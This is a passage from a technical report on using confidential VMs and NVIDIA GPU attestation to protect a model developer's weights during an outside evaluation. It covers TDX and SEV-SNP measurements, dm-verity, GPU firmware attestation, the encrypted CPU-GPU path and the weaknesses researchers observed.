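| Purpose | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Initial contents | MRTD | Launch measurement |
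| Later measurements | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | No such registers; a virtual TPM can replace them |
| Host debug access | Debug attribute | Debug bit in the guest policy |
| Data chosen by the VM | 64 bytes of report data | 64 bytes of report data |
| Patch level | Version numbers, for which Intel publishes a status | Version numbers, for which the verifier sets a minimum |

SEV-SNP has no run-time registers, so the launch measurement has to cover more. The usual method is to put hashes of the kernel, initrd and command line into the VM's initial memory, and the firmware checks the files against them. A virtual TPM, software that imitates the chip a PC uses to record boot measurements, can cover later stages. It has to run inside the confidential VM's boundary, or the host could forge its records.

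### Why the GPU depends on these measurements

The VM contains the CUDA libraries that programs use to access the GPU, the inference server that runs the model, and NVIDIA's kernel driver, which holds the keys for the encrypted link to the GPU. A malicious driver could leak those keys or copy the weights even if every GPU worked correctly.

The GPU's own report, which the next section covers, can't rule this out. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens security company CENSUS, found that the GPU's report covers the firmware the GPU runs but doesn't guarantee the integrity of the driver that loaded the firmware. CENSUS concludes that the driver has to be checked from the CPU side.

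### From the disk image to the bytes that run

The kernel's measurement doesn't cover the disk. The driver is normally a file on the disk that the kernel loads some seconds after it starts, and none of the steps described so far hash that file.

The most complete remedy is dm-verity, a Linux feature for read-only disks. When the developer and the evaluator build the image, a tool hashes every block of the disk, then repeatedly hashes the hashes until one root hash remains. They put the root hash in the kernel's command line. The kernel checks each block against it on every read and rejects altered blocks. An RTMR covers the command line, which contains the root hash, so one 48-byte value covers every file on the disk, including the driver, the CUDA libraries and the inference server.

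The VM loses this protection if it fetches software after it boots. CENSUS installed the NVIDIA driver and libraries with a script at first boot, which is common and convenient. In a VM set up this way, a correct kernel measurement doesn't show which driver is running. Standard cloud images may also run start-up commands supplied by the cloud provider, which would let the host operator run its own code inside the VM. The agreed image should have this feature turned off.

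Containers, the packages in which companies usually ship inference servers, have the same problem. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, a description of Confidential.ai's own product, note that the VM pulls its containers from a registry after the hardware has taken the launch measurement. They offer three remedies:

- **A measured list.** The image contains the hashes of the containers it may run.
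- **A measured signing key.** The image accepts any container signed with a particular key.
- **Encrypted containers.** A key service releases the decryption key only to a VM that passes attestation.

The list suits an evaluation best. It requires a new image for every new container, but an evaluation needs only one fixed set of containers. Whoever holds a signing key can approve different software later, so the developer and the evaluator would both have to sign. Encryption keeps the container secret from the host, but Asad and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove to a verifier which container is running.

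Another approach is to record files as the VM opens them. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes doing this with IMA, a part of the Linux kernel that hashes programs and other files before use. Intel's engineers modified IMA to extend an RTMR with each hash, but they warn that their kernel changes may never enter standard Linux. Linux has since gained a simpler interface. The Linux kernel documentation (2025) for version 6.16 describes files through which software in the VM can read the registers. In the patch that proposed the interface, Xing (2025), in *[PATCH v3 5/5] virt*, writing to a file extends the corresponding RTMR. An agreed start-up program could use this to record a container's hash in RTMR3 before running it.

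IMA has two weaknesses. The final register value depends on the order in which the VM opened the files, which varies from one boot to the next, so the verifier must check the whole log instead of comparing one value. IMA also measures only the files its policy selects. Inference servers are largely Python code, which a policy limited to executable programs would miss because the interpreter reads it as ordinary files.

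The next table shows where each kind of tampering would appear in the CPU's evidence.

| Change | Where it shows |
|---|---|
| Different virtual firmware | MRTD |
| Different kernel, initrd or command line | RTMR1 or RTMR2, depending on the boot method |
| Debug mode switched on | Debug attribute only |
| Different driver in a rebuilt dm-verity image | The register that covers the command line |
| Driver altered on a finished dm-verity disk | The kernel refuses to read it |
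| Different driver on an ordinary disk | Nowhere |
| Different container fetched after boot | Nowhere, unless measured software checks or records it |
| Attack on a bug in approved software | Nowhere |

### Where the expected values come from

For the software they choose themselves, the developer and the evaluator can use a reproducible build, which turns the same source code into exactly the same file every time. Each side builds the image on its own computer, and they compare hashes before the test, so neither has to trust the other's build machine. They can't rebuild NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA libraries, but both can use the same published package and confirm that its hash matches.

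They have less control over the layers underneath. CENSUS tested how much an outsider can verify, using early-access A3 machines on Google Cloud with Intel Sapphire Rapids processors and H100 GPUs. Its engineers took a standard Ubuntu 24.04 image and packed the kernel, initrd and command line into one file, a unified kernel image. They booted a confidential VM from it, calculated expected values from the event log and compared them with the quote. They also tried to rebuild Intel's components from source.

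| Component | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TDX module | MRSEAM | No official way to rebuild it and check the hash |
| Virtual firmware | MRTD | Reproduced with Google's tool, but source code not public |
| Firmware configuration | RTMR0 | Not calculated in advance |
| Kernel image | RTMR1 | Exact match |
| Later boot stages | RTMR2 | Zero, as expected with this boot method |
| Quoting enclave | Its own hash | Rebuilt from source, exact match |

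RTMR3 was probably zero too, since the report lists RTMR2 twice where it seems to mean both.

CENSUS regards the results as strong evidence that a client can calculate the baseline measurements in advance. The results support this for the kernel, but less well for the VM as a whole, because the engineers left out RTMR0, whose contents vary and are harder to reproduce. Firmware normally records the ACPI tables in RTMR0, and these tables can contain small programs that the guest kernel runs. If a verifier ignores RTMR0, the host operator could influence the VM in some ways without being detected.

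Another weakness is that outsiders can't read the source code of Google's firmware, so the MRTD result shows them that the VM started with that firmware but not what the firmware does. On Google Cloud, Google is also the host operator, which the VM is supposed to keep out, yet it wrote the first code that runs inside. The developer and the evaluator could avoid this by choosing a host that lets them supply open-source firmware, which they would compile themselves and check through MRTD.

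They have to trust Intel about the TDX module. The quote's field for the module's signer was empty in the test, which Intel told CENSUS is normal when Intel is the signer. Relying on Intel here adds little to the trust they already place in it as the maker of the processor. The study dates from April 2025 and used a preview service, so they should check whether Intel now offers a way to rebuild the module.

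Online verification services can save effort, but their results still need to be checked. CENSUS also used Intel's service, which examines a quote and returns a signed verdict. During testing, the engineers found an apparently unintentional bug in the service and reported it to Intel. They advise clients to verify the verdict's signature and compare its contents with the original quote.

### Reading the patch status

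Matching measurements don't help much if the processor has a known flaw. Each quote therefore carries security version numbers, which Intel raises when it fixes a vulnerability. The verifier downloads Intel's current list of patch levels for that processor model and looks for the highest level whose requirements the machine fully meets.

| | Processor microcode | TDX module | Certification enclave | Status |
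|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest level | 7 | 5 | 13 | UpToDate |
| Older level | 6 | 5 | 11 | OutOfDate |
| This machine | 7 | 5 | 11 | OutOfDate |

The certification enclave, the Intel program that certifies the quoting enclave's key, is two versions behind, which is enough to put the whole machine at the older level.

The blockchain project Oasis checks Intel quotes with software that recognizes these statuses and some combinations of them. The last column gives a suggested policy for the evaluation.

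| Status | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | All of Intel's current fixes are in place | Continue |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The software in the VM may need its own protection against a known flaw | Continue only if the agreed image has it |
| ConfigurationNeeded | A setting on the host may leave a flaw open | Have the host change it and repeat the check |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks a security fix | Withhold the keys |
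| Revoked | Intel has withdrawn its trust in the machine or its keys | Use another machine |

The developer has more reason to refuse an OutOfDate machine than an ordinary cloud customer, who might accept one for a few weeks while the provider installs a patch. The host operator decides when to patch and could leave a known flaw open on purpose. The developer should ask the verifier for the date of the machine's patch level and the relevant security advisories, then have the host update any outdated components. According to Intel, a fix at the processor level takes effect only after the machine restarts, while the host can replace the TDX module and the enclaves without a restart. A new certification enclave also needs a new certificate. After the update, the developer should require a new VM and a new quote before releasing the key.

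Starting a new VM matters because the host can update the TDX module while a VM is running. The quote then has two version fields, one for the module that started the VM and one for the module running now. If only the second is current, the VM ran on the flawed version before the update, when someone could have attacked it.

An UpToDate result can be out of date if the verifier used an old copy of Intel's list. Kostal and colleagues include the list's version number in the verifier's result, so the developer can require a minimum version. Intel has also warned that its verification library may leave out advisories about the TDX module, so a short list of advisories isn't reassuring, although the status and date remain correct. Even a current UpToDate result covers only flaws that Intel has fixed, and it doesn't protect against someone who has stolen a machine's signing key, a threat discussed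 in a later section.

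## Attesting the GPU's firmware and driver

The CPU's quote doesn't cover the eight GPUs. Each one boots its own firmware, has its own identity key and signs its own attestation report.

### From power-on to a working GPU

Besides the cores that run the model, a Hopper or Blackwell GPU contains several small processors that start, manage and protect the chip. They boot in sequence, and NVIDIA signs the firmware for each stage.

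On some boards, the first stage is a separate chip, the external root of trust, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* identifies as Microchip's CEC1736. According to an NVIDIA engineer in the developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, this chip controls the board's flash memory, including updates, and checks the firmware of the first processor inside the GPU.

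That processor is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it starts as soon as the GPU has power, without help from the host's CPU, and runs code from read-only memory. This code also checks the FSP's firmware, so on a board with the external chip, the firmware must pass two separate checks.

The GPU System Processor (GSP) comes next. It initializes the GPU and manages its resources. Its firmware ships with the NVIDIA driver, so a driver update can also change what runs on the GPU. The driver puts the firmware in memory that the host can alter, then sends the FSP the firmware's location, a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP copies a small first program from that memory, then verifies and starts it. This program then verifies and starts the GSP's main firmware. If the host operator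 tampers with either file, the GPU should refuse to run it.

A public key that arrives with the signature can't show who made the signature, so the FSP must have some built-in way to recognize NVIDIA's keys. The Linux documentation doesn't describe this mechanism.

The last stage is SEC2, a security processor that decrypts and verifies what the VM sends and erases GPU memory after use.

None of these checks stops the host operator from choosing the wrong mode. The host writes the mode to a memory chip on the card, and the GPU adopts it at the next reset. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) explains that the mode can't change while the GPU is running and that every reset erases the GPU's memory and keys. To turn off the protections after the developer had loaded the weights, the operator would have to reset the GPU, which would erase the weights. The attestation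 report also records the mode.

### Which processor signs the report

NVIDIA has given three different accounts of which processor handles security. The first two rows follow how *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* interprets the talk and the patents.

| NVIDIA source | Sets up confidential mode | Produces the attestation report |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 conference talk | FSP | FSP |
| Patents | SEC2 | SEC2 |
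| Forum answers | Not stated | GSP, in a partition reserved for attestation |

In the study, researchers from IBM and Ohio State University favour SEC2 and write that only SEC2 can read the GPU's fused identity key. But they also link the GPU's identity certificate to the GSP's read-only boot code, which fits the forum answers better. They suggest that NVIDIA moved functions between processors as the design evolved.

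Sources also disagree about Blackwell. The Linux kernel documentation gives Hopper and Blackwell the same boot sequence, in which SEC2 has no part in starting the GSP. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, SEC2 started it. The IBM and Ohio State researchers found code in NVIDIA's own driver that suggests SEC2 can also start the GSP from Blackwell onwards. Both accounts could be right if Blackwell supports two boot methods.

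The researchers argue that the difference doesn't affect security, because all these processors are inside the trust boundary. That argument is reasonable for deciding whether to release the weights. The difference would matter more if somebody found a flaw in one of the processors, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the flaw exposed the signing keys and would have to rely on NVIDIA's answer.

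### A signing key that depends on the firmware

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different secret key into the fuses of each GPU and issues a certificate for it. This device identity key stays the same for the life of the chip. The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives when it boots:

attestation key = derive(device secret, firmware measurements).

The same secret and firmware always produce the same key, and changing the firmware changes the key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, linking the report to one physical GPU.

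Deriving a new attestation key when the firmware changes limits the damage from a stolen key. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in firmware version A to extract the key. After an update to version B, the GPU derives a new key that the attacker doesn't have. The attacker can still sign false reports with the old key, and its certificate is still genuine. But that certificate contains an identifier for version A's firmware, and the verifier checks that the report has the same identifier, so the attacker can't use the old key to claim that the GPU is running version B.

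NVIDIA's verification result shows only whether the two identifiers match, not whether they belong to safe firmware. To reject version A, the developer would have to read the identifier from the certificate and compare it with a list of known bad versions, or NVIDIA would have to revoke the certificate.

### How the verifier checks a report

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the checks in NVIDIA's verification software:

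1. **Fetch the certificates.** The chain has five. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and device identity key. The driver supplies those for the NVIDIA authority that signed the device certificate, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root.
2. **Replace the root.** The verifier swaps the root certificate it received for its own stored copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a chain that ended in the attacker's own root, and every signature in it would be valid.
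3. **Check for revocation.** The verifier asks an online NVIDIA service whether each certificate is still good.
4. **Request the report.** The verifier sends a 32-byte nonce through the driver, and the GPU includes it in the signed report.
5. **Check the signature.** The verifier uses the public key in the attestation certificate.
6. **Compare the measurements.** The report has 64 measurement records, and the verifier compares their hashes with the values that NVIDIA allows.

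For the last step, the verifier needs two RIMs, NVIDIA's signed manifests. One covers the driver package and the other covers the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier looks up the manifests using the driver and VBIOS versions in the report. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, gives NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 as an example manifest name. Each manifest has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier also checks against a stored root. If any measurement differs from the allowed values, the GPU fails.

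The measurements cover hardware settings as well as firmware. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list these groups for the H100:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed hardware settings | Fuses that control debugging and firmware revocation |
| VBIOS | Signatures of the firmware on the card, tables used at start-up |
| Firmware from the driver package | Code for the security processors |
| Start-up state | PCIe firewall, debugging interfaces |
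| Run-time state | Production or development policy, isolation between TEEs |

The "Driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver package loads onto the GPU, which answers the question in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The two sides still need the CPU-side measurement of the disk image for the kernel driver itself.

Some measurements can change after boot, and software in the VM can request a new report at any time. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, although its release notes recommend doing it regularly. Regular attestation is better for an evaluation that lasts several days, because a change in the GPU's run-time state would appear only in a new report.

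### NVIDIA's service or a local verifier

NVIDIA runs a Remote Attestation Service, which it released for general use with the H100 in July 2023. The user sends the GPU's report and certificates, and the service returns a signed result. NVIDIA also offers software that runs the checks on the user's own machine.

A local verifier checks the report itself instead of asking NVIDIA to, but it still gets its manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA (Intel, 2026). Intel offers local verification as an option in its attestation service, Intel Trust Authority.

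| | NVIDIA's remote service | Local verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | NVIDIA | The developer or evaluator |
| What must be online | The remote service | NVIDIA's revocation service, and a source of manifests |
| What NVIDIA receives | Every GPU's full report and certificates | Revocation queries and requests for manifests |
| Who decides which values are good | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, unless the user adds stricter rules |

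Both methods could reveal to NVIDIA when a test starts and which GPUs it uses, because the revocation check covers each GPU's own certificate. A developer that reaches the remote service through Intel also gives this information to Intel. Neither method reveals to NVIDIA which model the developer is testing.

NVIDIA could prevent an evaluation by withholding a manifest, revoking a certificate or taking a service offline, and so could an ordinary outage. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's remote service is slow or unavailable, Intel won't return a result, and the nonce may expire before the service recovers. NVIDIA also doesn't guarantee availability to users without an API key, so the developer and the evaluator should get one and test the whole process before they book the machine.

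The signatures on the manifests prevent the host operator from changing the reference values, but NVIDIA could still sign a new manifest with reference values for different firmware, and both methods would accept that firmware. To detect this, the developer and the evaluator can save the manifests when they agree on the image, then compare them with the ones NVIDIA supplies on the day of the test. NVIDIA's software lets users choose the address it fetches manifests from, so the two sides could also serve the saved copies themselves.

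Saved manifests eventually stop working because their certificates expire. In Intel's sample result for a Blackwell server, the certificate chain for the VBIOS manifest expires in October 2027 and the one for the driver manifest in December 2027. Even before then, the revocation check has to stay online, because a saved response can't show whether NVIDIA has since revoked a certificate.

In the example, it is best for the developer and the evaluator to run separate local verifiers on their own machines. Each sends its own nonce and receives the signed reports, so neither has to accept a verification result from the other, the host operator or the VM.

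### What the READY state enforces

A GPU in full confidential mode doesn't accept work until somebody marks it as ready. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys, which protect its traffic with the VM, only after the attestation chain validates. If that were correct, the hardware would not work with a VM that had skipped attestation.

Other sources describe a much weaker control. In Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's start-up sequence, the driver and the GPU establish their session before verification takes place. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that the user can choose to put the GPU into the READY state once the checks succeed. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the driver rejects workloads until NVIDIA's attestation software or the user sets a "GPU-Ready bit".

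These accounts are more convincing because Asad and Grunseid studied performance, did not audit any security property, and mentioned the session keys only as background. They may have meant the keys to the model, which a key service should withhold until attestation passes.

The READY bit therefore protects against a careless user but not a dishonest one, because a start-up script could set it without checking the report. In developer-tools mode the bit is already set, although a GPU in that mode fails attestation. The developer should release the weights based on the signed reports and ignore READY. The agreed image should still leave the bit off until verification succeeds, and both sides can confirm this when they inspect the image.

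### How problems appear in the result

Intel's sample of a passing result for GPUs in a Blackwell server has one overall value, which is true if every GPU passed, and a separate set of claims for each GPU. Each set shows that debugging is disabled, secure boot is on and the measurements match, and gives the nonce, the driver and VBIOS versions, and an identifier unique to the GPU. The developer should check for eight different identifiers, because one passing GPU could otherwise supply all eight sets of claims.

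Failures appear in different parts of the result. The table draws on NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* and its list of error codes.

| Problem | What the output shows |
|---|---|
| Firmware or settings don't match the manifests | Measurement comparison failed |
| NVIDIA lists no manifest for the version | Manifest lookup failed |
| The manifest is for another version | Version mismatch |
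| NVIDIA has revoked a certificate | Certificate status and reason for revocation |
| NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold | Attestation warning |
| Somebody sent an old report | Nonce mismatch |
| Somebody altered the report | Invalid signature |
| The version is outdated but still has a valid manifest | Version number only |

An outdated version is the easiest problem to miss because the verifier looks up the manifest for whatever version the GPU reports, even if it isn't the newest. If NVIDIA still publishes that manifest and its certificates are valid, the GPU can pass with firmware that has a known flaw. Intel's processor check has an OutOfDate status for this situation, but the sample GPU result has no equivalent. The developer has to read NVIDIA's security notices, choose minimum versions and reject anything older, even when the overall result is true.

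The developer should also require the warning field to be empty, because NVIDIA fills it in when it has put a certificate on hold.

Some failures have harmless causes. A failed manifest lookup may mean that NVIDIA doesn't support the version for confidential computing, but a network problem can also prevent the download. Another possible cause is an outdated verifier. For Blackwell, NVIDIA requires version 2.6.0 or later of its local verifier.

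A measurement mismatch can have a harmless cause. NVIDIA has a repair process for Hopper GPUs that permanently turns off faulty memory channels by programming fuses. This changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers older than 550.127.05 don't recognize the change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU can fail in the same way as a tampered one.

The developer shouldn't accept the host operator's word that a repair caused the failure. The two sides should put a newer driver in the image and attest the GPU again, or use another GPU. With a new driver, both sides would have to inspect and approve the image again.

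### Attesting the switches

NVIDIA's software can also attest the four NVSwitches of a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode, much as it attests the GPUs. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists a result for each switch's architecture and measurements, along with an overall result. The developer and the evaluator therefore need twelve good reports from this server, eight from GPUs and four from switches.

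On a Blackwell server, the host operator keeps control of the switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested confidential VMs on a server with eight B300s. The host runs NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, which divides the GPUs into groups and sets the switches' routing tables. The VM can verify the GPUs' reports and see whether its links appear healthy, but it can't verify which Fabric Manager software the host used or where the routing tables send the traffic.

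NVLink encryption should limit the harm, because if the host redirected traffic to another GPU, that GPU would need the right key to read it. Yin and Wang didn't test an attack by a malicious Fabric Manager, so this protection depends on NVIDIA's key handling, which outsiders can't inspect. They suggest running Fabric Manager in an attestable VM and signing the routing tables. Until NVIDIA offers something similar, the host operator can disrupt the links, and the developer and the evaluator must rely on the encryption to keep the data secret.

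### What a pass proves

Passing attestation shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA signed and listed, with settings that NVIDIA approved, but not that the firmware is free of flaws or backdoors.

The developer and the evaluator can't rebuild most of the GPU's firmware from source, as they can with the VM's software, because the code that runs on the GPU's security processors is closed. NVIDIA has published the source code only for its kernel driver and some attestation tools. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud also list encrypted firmware among Hopper's security features, and encryption makes even the compiled firmware harder for outsiders to analyse.

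Researchers can still test the firmware from outside, as the IBM and Ohio State team did on an H100. In confidential mode, a firewall should hide most of the GPU's control registers from the host. The team read the whole 16-megabyte register area in about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. The share of reads that returned a value other than zero or an error code fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 reads, with it on.

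The result is good evidence that the firewall works on that GPU, but NVIDIA has not publicly documented each register that remains visible. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain what these registers do and why the host needs them. An attestation report can confirm that the firewall has the settings NVIDIA intended, but not whether it is safe to leave those registers open.

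## Checking the encrypted path between CPU and GPU

Even when all eight GPUs pass attestation, the weights still have to move from the confidential VM into GPU memory. They pass through a bounce buffer and a PCIe link, both of which the host operator can access, so the weights' secrecy depends on encryption between the VM and each GPU.

### Agreeing on the keys

The NVIDIA driver in the VM and the firmware on the GPU agree on encryption keys while the driver loads. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for proving a device's identity and setting up an encrypted session. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the driver opens the session and the GPU's management processor (GSP) responds.

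Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the session starts with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties compute the same secret even though an eavesdropper sees every message. Here is a toy version in which both sides publicly agree on the base 5 and the modulus 23 (they keep only the remainder after dividing by 23):

| Step | Driver | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a secret number | 7 | 3 |
| Raise 5 to that power and send the remainder | 17 | 10 |
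| Raise the number received to one's own secret power | 10⁷ gives 14 | 17³ gives 14 |

Both sides now have 14. The host operator has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10, and with numbers this small it could find the secrets by trial and error. Nobody knows a practical way to find them with the much larger numbers that real systems use.

The exchange alone doesn't authenticate either side, so the host operator could run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU. The GPU therefore has to authenticate itself with its certified keys. The next section covers whether the GPU at the other end of the session is also the one in the attestation report.

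The session keys last until the GPU resets. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that a GPU in confidential mode allows only one driver load per boot and locks itself after the driver exits. If the driver unloads during the evaluation, the host has to reset the GPU, which erases the weights. The agreed image should turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU.

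### From the VM to the GPU

The processor blocks the GPU from reading the VM's private memory, as NVIDIA explains, so the GPU can't fetch the weights from there. Each block of weights instead takes this route:

1. The agreed program decrypts the block from the developer's file into the VM's private memory.
2. NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts the block again with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also produces a tag for detecting changes. It puts the ciphertext and the tag in the bounce buffer.
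3. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, reads them over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks the tag and decrypts the block into the Compute Protected Region (CPR), the part of GPU memory that hardware firewalls close to the outside.

The block changes form along the way:

| Location | Form of the weights | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's file | Ciphertext | The developer's key |
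| VM's private memory | Readable inside the VM only | The CPU's isolation and memory encryption |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe | Ciphertext with a tag | A session key for one copy engine |
| CPR on an H100 | Plaintext | Hardware firewalls |

The model's answers return by the reverse route under a different key.

The CPR takes up most of the GPU's memory. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud write that the small remainder holds encrypted commands and encrypted data moving between GPUs. One firewall blocks the CPU from the CPR, and another blocks other GPUs. The cores that run the model can't read or write outside the CPR, and the copy engines can do so only with encryption on. A faulty program on the GPU therefore shouldn't be able to write plaintext weights where the host can read them. The program could still pass the weights to malicious software inside the VM.

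Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud attribute the encryption in step 2 to the NVIDIA driver. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper by IBM and Ohio State researchers, gives more detail. The part of the driver that runs alongside the application gets its keys from the kernel driver and calls OpenSSL, an encryption library. The researchers could see the keys by using a modified copy of OpenSSL in their own VM.

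They controlled the VM, so they didn't break NVIDIA's design. But a host operator who got an altered OpenSSL into the developer's VM could use the same keys to decrypt the weights in the bounce buffer. The measured disk image has to cover ordinary libraries such as OpenSSL as well as NVIDIA's software.

### How counters stop replay

Encryption hides the weights, but the host operator could still deliver an encrypted block twice or deliver blocks out of order. AES-GCM prevents this by combining the key with an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that changes for every message. The changing IV also ensures that identical blocks produce different ciphertexts.

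Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the sender and the receiver each keep their own count. The receiver decrypts with the IV that it expects and ignores any IV sent with the message. If the count starts at 1, the GPU responds like this:

| What the host delivers | IV used by the VM | IV expected by the GPU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1 | 1 | Accepted |
| Block 2 | 2 | 2 | Accepted |
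| Block 2 again | 2 | 3 | Tag check fails |
| Block 4, with block 3 held back | 4 | 3 | Tag check fails |
| Block 3 with one bit changed | 3 | 3 | Tag check fails |

The last three rows show alternative events after block 2 is delivered. In all three, decryption fails and the software reports an error. The developer and the evaluator can't tell from the error whether somebody attacked the link or the hardware malfunctioned. They should discard the run either way, and move to another host if the errors continue.

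AES-GCM becomes unsafe if a sender uses the same key and IV for two different messages. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the software must replace the key after 2⁹⁶ − 1 messages, which is more than any evaluation could send. But NVIDIA also warns that a Protected PCIe session can run out of IV values, so the IV's counter is presumably much shorter than 96 bits.

NVIDIA's software doesn't replace keys automatically in every mode. The white paper states that it replaces them automatically, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list key rotation as unsupported on the RTX PRO 6000. Before a run of several days, the two sides should check whether their exact configuration supports it.

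### Forty-four keys for one GPU

The driver and the GPU don't use their shared secret directly. They derive separate keys from it for different jobs, and the IBM and Ohio State researchers counted 44 on an H100:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies, with one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Small memory transfers, with one key per direction | 2 |
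| GSP | Notices of two types of memory fault | 2 |
| SEC2 | Encryption and signing, separately for applications and the kernel | 4 |
| SEC2 | Encryption and signing of commands that erase memory | 2 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data, with separate keys for each direction and for applications and the kernel | 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 |
| Total | | 44 |

The copy engines here are logical engines that schedule work for the physical hardware. The model's weights should be encrypted with one of the eight keys for application data going to the GPU, and its answers with one of the eight keys for application data coming back.

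Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. An attacker with an application's key for one copy engine can't use it to sign commands from the kernel. This protection fails if the attacker gets the master secret in the kernel driver's memory, because all 44 keys derive from it.

Several channels can share a copy engine and its keys, but each channel keeps its own counters. The channels must therefore take their IVs from ranges that don't overlap, or two messages could be encrypted with the same key and IV.

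### How the researchers tested the path

The researchers used a server with two AMD EPYC 9634 processors, SEV-SNP and eight H100s. Multi-GPU confidential mode wasn't available on their host, so they gave one GPU to a confidential VM. They tested two VMs, one with driver 550.54.15 and CUDA 12.4 and the other with driver 570.86.15 and CUDA 12.8.

The researchers added code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers to record which keys and processors each transfer used. They also dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious host operator could. CUDA's own libraries are closed, so the researchers could only watch how these libraries interacted with the drivers and OpenSSL.

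This is the closest outside examination of the path that NVIDIA's software takes, but it covers a different machine from the one in the example. It doesn't include tests of Blackwell, Intel processors or several GPUs in one VM, and NVIDIA has since released newer drivers.

In the register scan from the previous section, 99.78% of reads returned zero in confidential mode. The slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describe this as hiding 99.78% of the control registers, which overstates the effect. With the mode off, about 12% of reads already returned zero and 80% returned an error, and a zero doesn't show whether a register exists at that address. The drop in readable values to 1,042 is more informative.

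The researchers read the registers but didn't try writing to them, so the scan can't show whether the host can change them. The scan also didn't measure the firewall around the CPR, which matters more for protecting the weights.

### What they found on the six paths

The VM and the GPU exchange data in six ways. The table separates what the researchers observed from what they think an attacker could do with it.

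| Path | What it carries | Observed weakness | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Instructions for managing the GPU | The host can read queue metadata, but not the commands | Reordering, repeating or skipping commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small pieces of management data | Large transfers take visibly longer than small ones | Inferring transfer sizes from timing |
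| GPU memory faults | Notices of invalid memory accesses | The host can see when a new notice arrives | Very little, because faults are rare |
| Unified Virtual Memory | Movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | SEC2's queue metadata and completion signals have no protection | Pointing SEC2 at different commands, though it checks their signatures |
| Memory erasure | Orders to wipe freed memory | The host can read the orders, and the completion signals have no protection | Forging a signal that the erasure has finished |
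| CUDA | Weights, program code and launches of work on the GPU | Not assessed, because the software is closed | Unknown |

The evidence for the GSP command queue is the most direct, because the researchers read its metadata from the hypervisor. The metadata show when the driver sends a command and how many pieces the command has. The researchers write that an attacker could sometimes use this to identify the type of command with high accuracy, but they don't give a measured success rate. They also didn't demonstrate the reordering attack, which they say may partially undermine integrity.

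For the timing result, they recorded 4,394 transfers through the GSP over a VM's lifetime. Transfers between 8 and 256 bytes took roughly the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Somebody watching from the host might distinguish large transfers from small ones, but probably not 16 bytes from 64. Even if every transfer had been 4,096 bytes, the total would have been only 18 MB, far less than the weights of a large model, which need the copy engines instead.

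Unified Virtual Memory lets programs treat CPU and GPU memory as one address space. In confidential mode, SEC2 first checks signed commands that set up 16 pairs of protected channels. Later commands, which contain memory addresses and change with each operation, travel encrypted through these channels. The weakness affects only the set-up stage, where SEC2's signature check should stop an attacker from substituting commands.

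On the erasure path, SEC2 can't send the driver a protected completion signal because its hardware can't encrypt data. The researchers write that the reason for this limitation is unclear and that NVIDIA needs to clarify it.

### What this means for weights and results

The researchers demonstrated that information about the GPU's activity leaks, and most of it concerns management commands. They didn't recover any weights or alter any results.

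The developer's main uncertainty is the CUDA path, because the weights travel on it. The researchers saw CUDA's libraries fetch the copy engines' keys and call OpenSSL to encrypt data. They reasoned that the weights must travel encrypted, but they call this speculation and couldn't confirm it for every transfer. In their slides, they conclude that NVIDIA's system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it", though for the CUDA path, the claim about bulk data relies partly on NVIDIA's own assurances.

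The developer can test this before sending the real weights. It can load a harmless model that contains a recognizable pattern and ask a trusted host operator, perhaps on the developer's own test server, to search the shared memory for that pattern. Finding the pattern would prove a leak, while an empty search would offer some reassurance, though it could miss a brief exposure.

Traffic patterns could also reveal something about the model's design. The study cites earlier work that reconstructed neural networks from traffic on memory and PCIe buses. Encryption makes this harder, and the study did not attempt it from the sizes and times that remain visible. The developer should expect the host to learn when the model is busy, and perhaps some of its structure.

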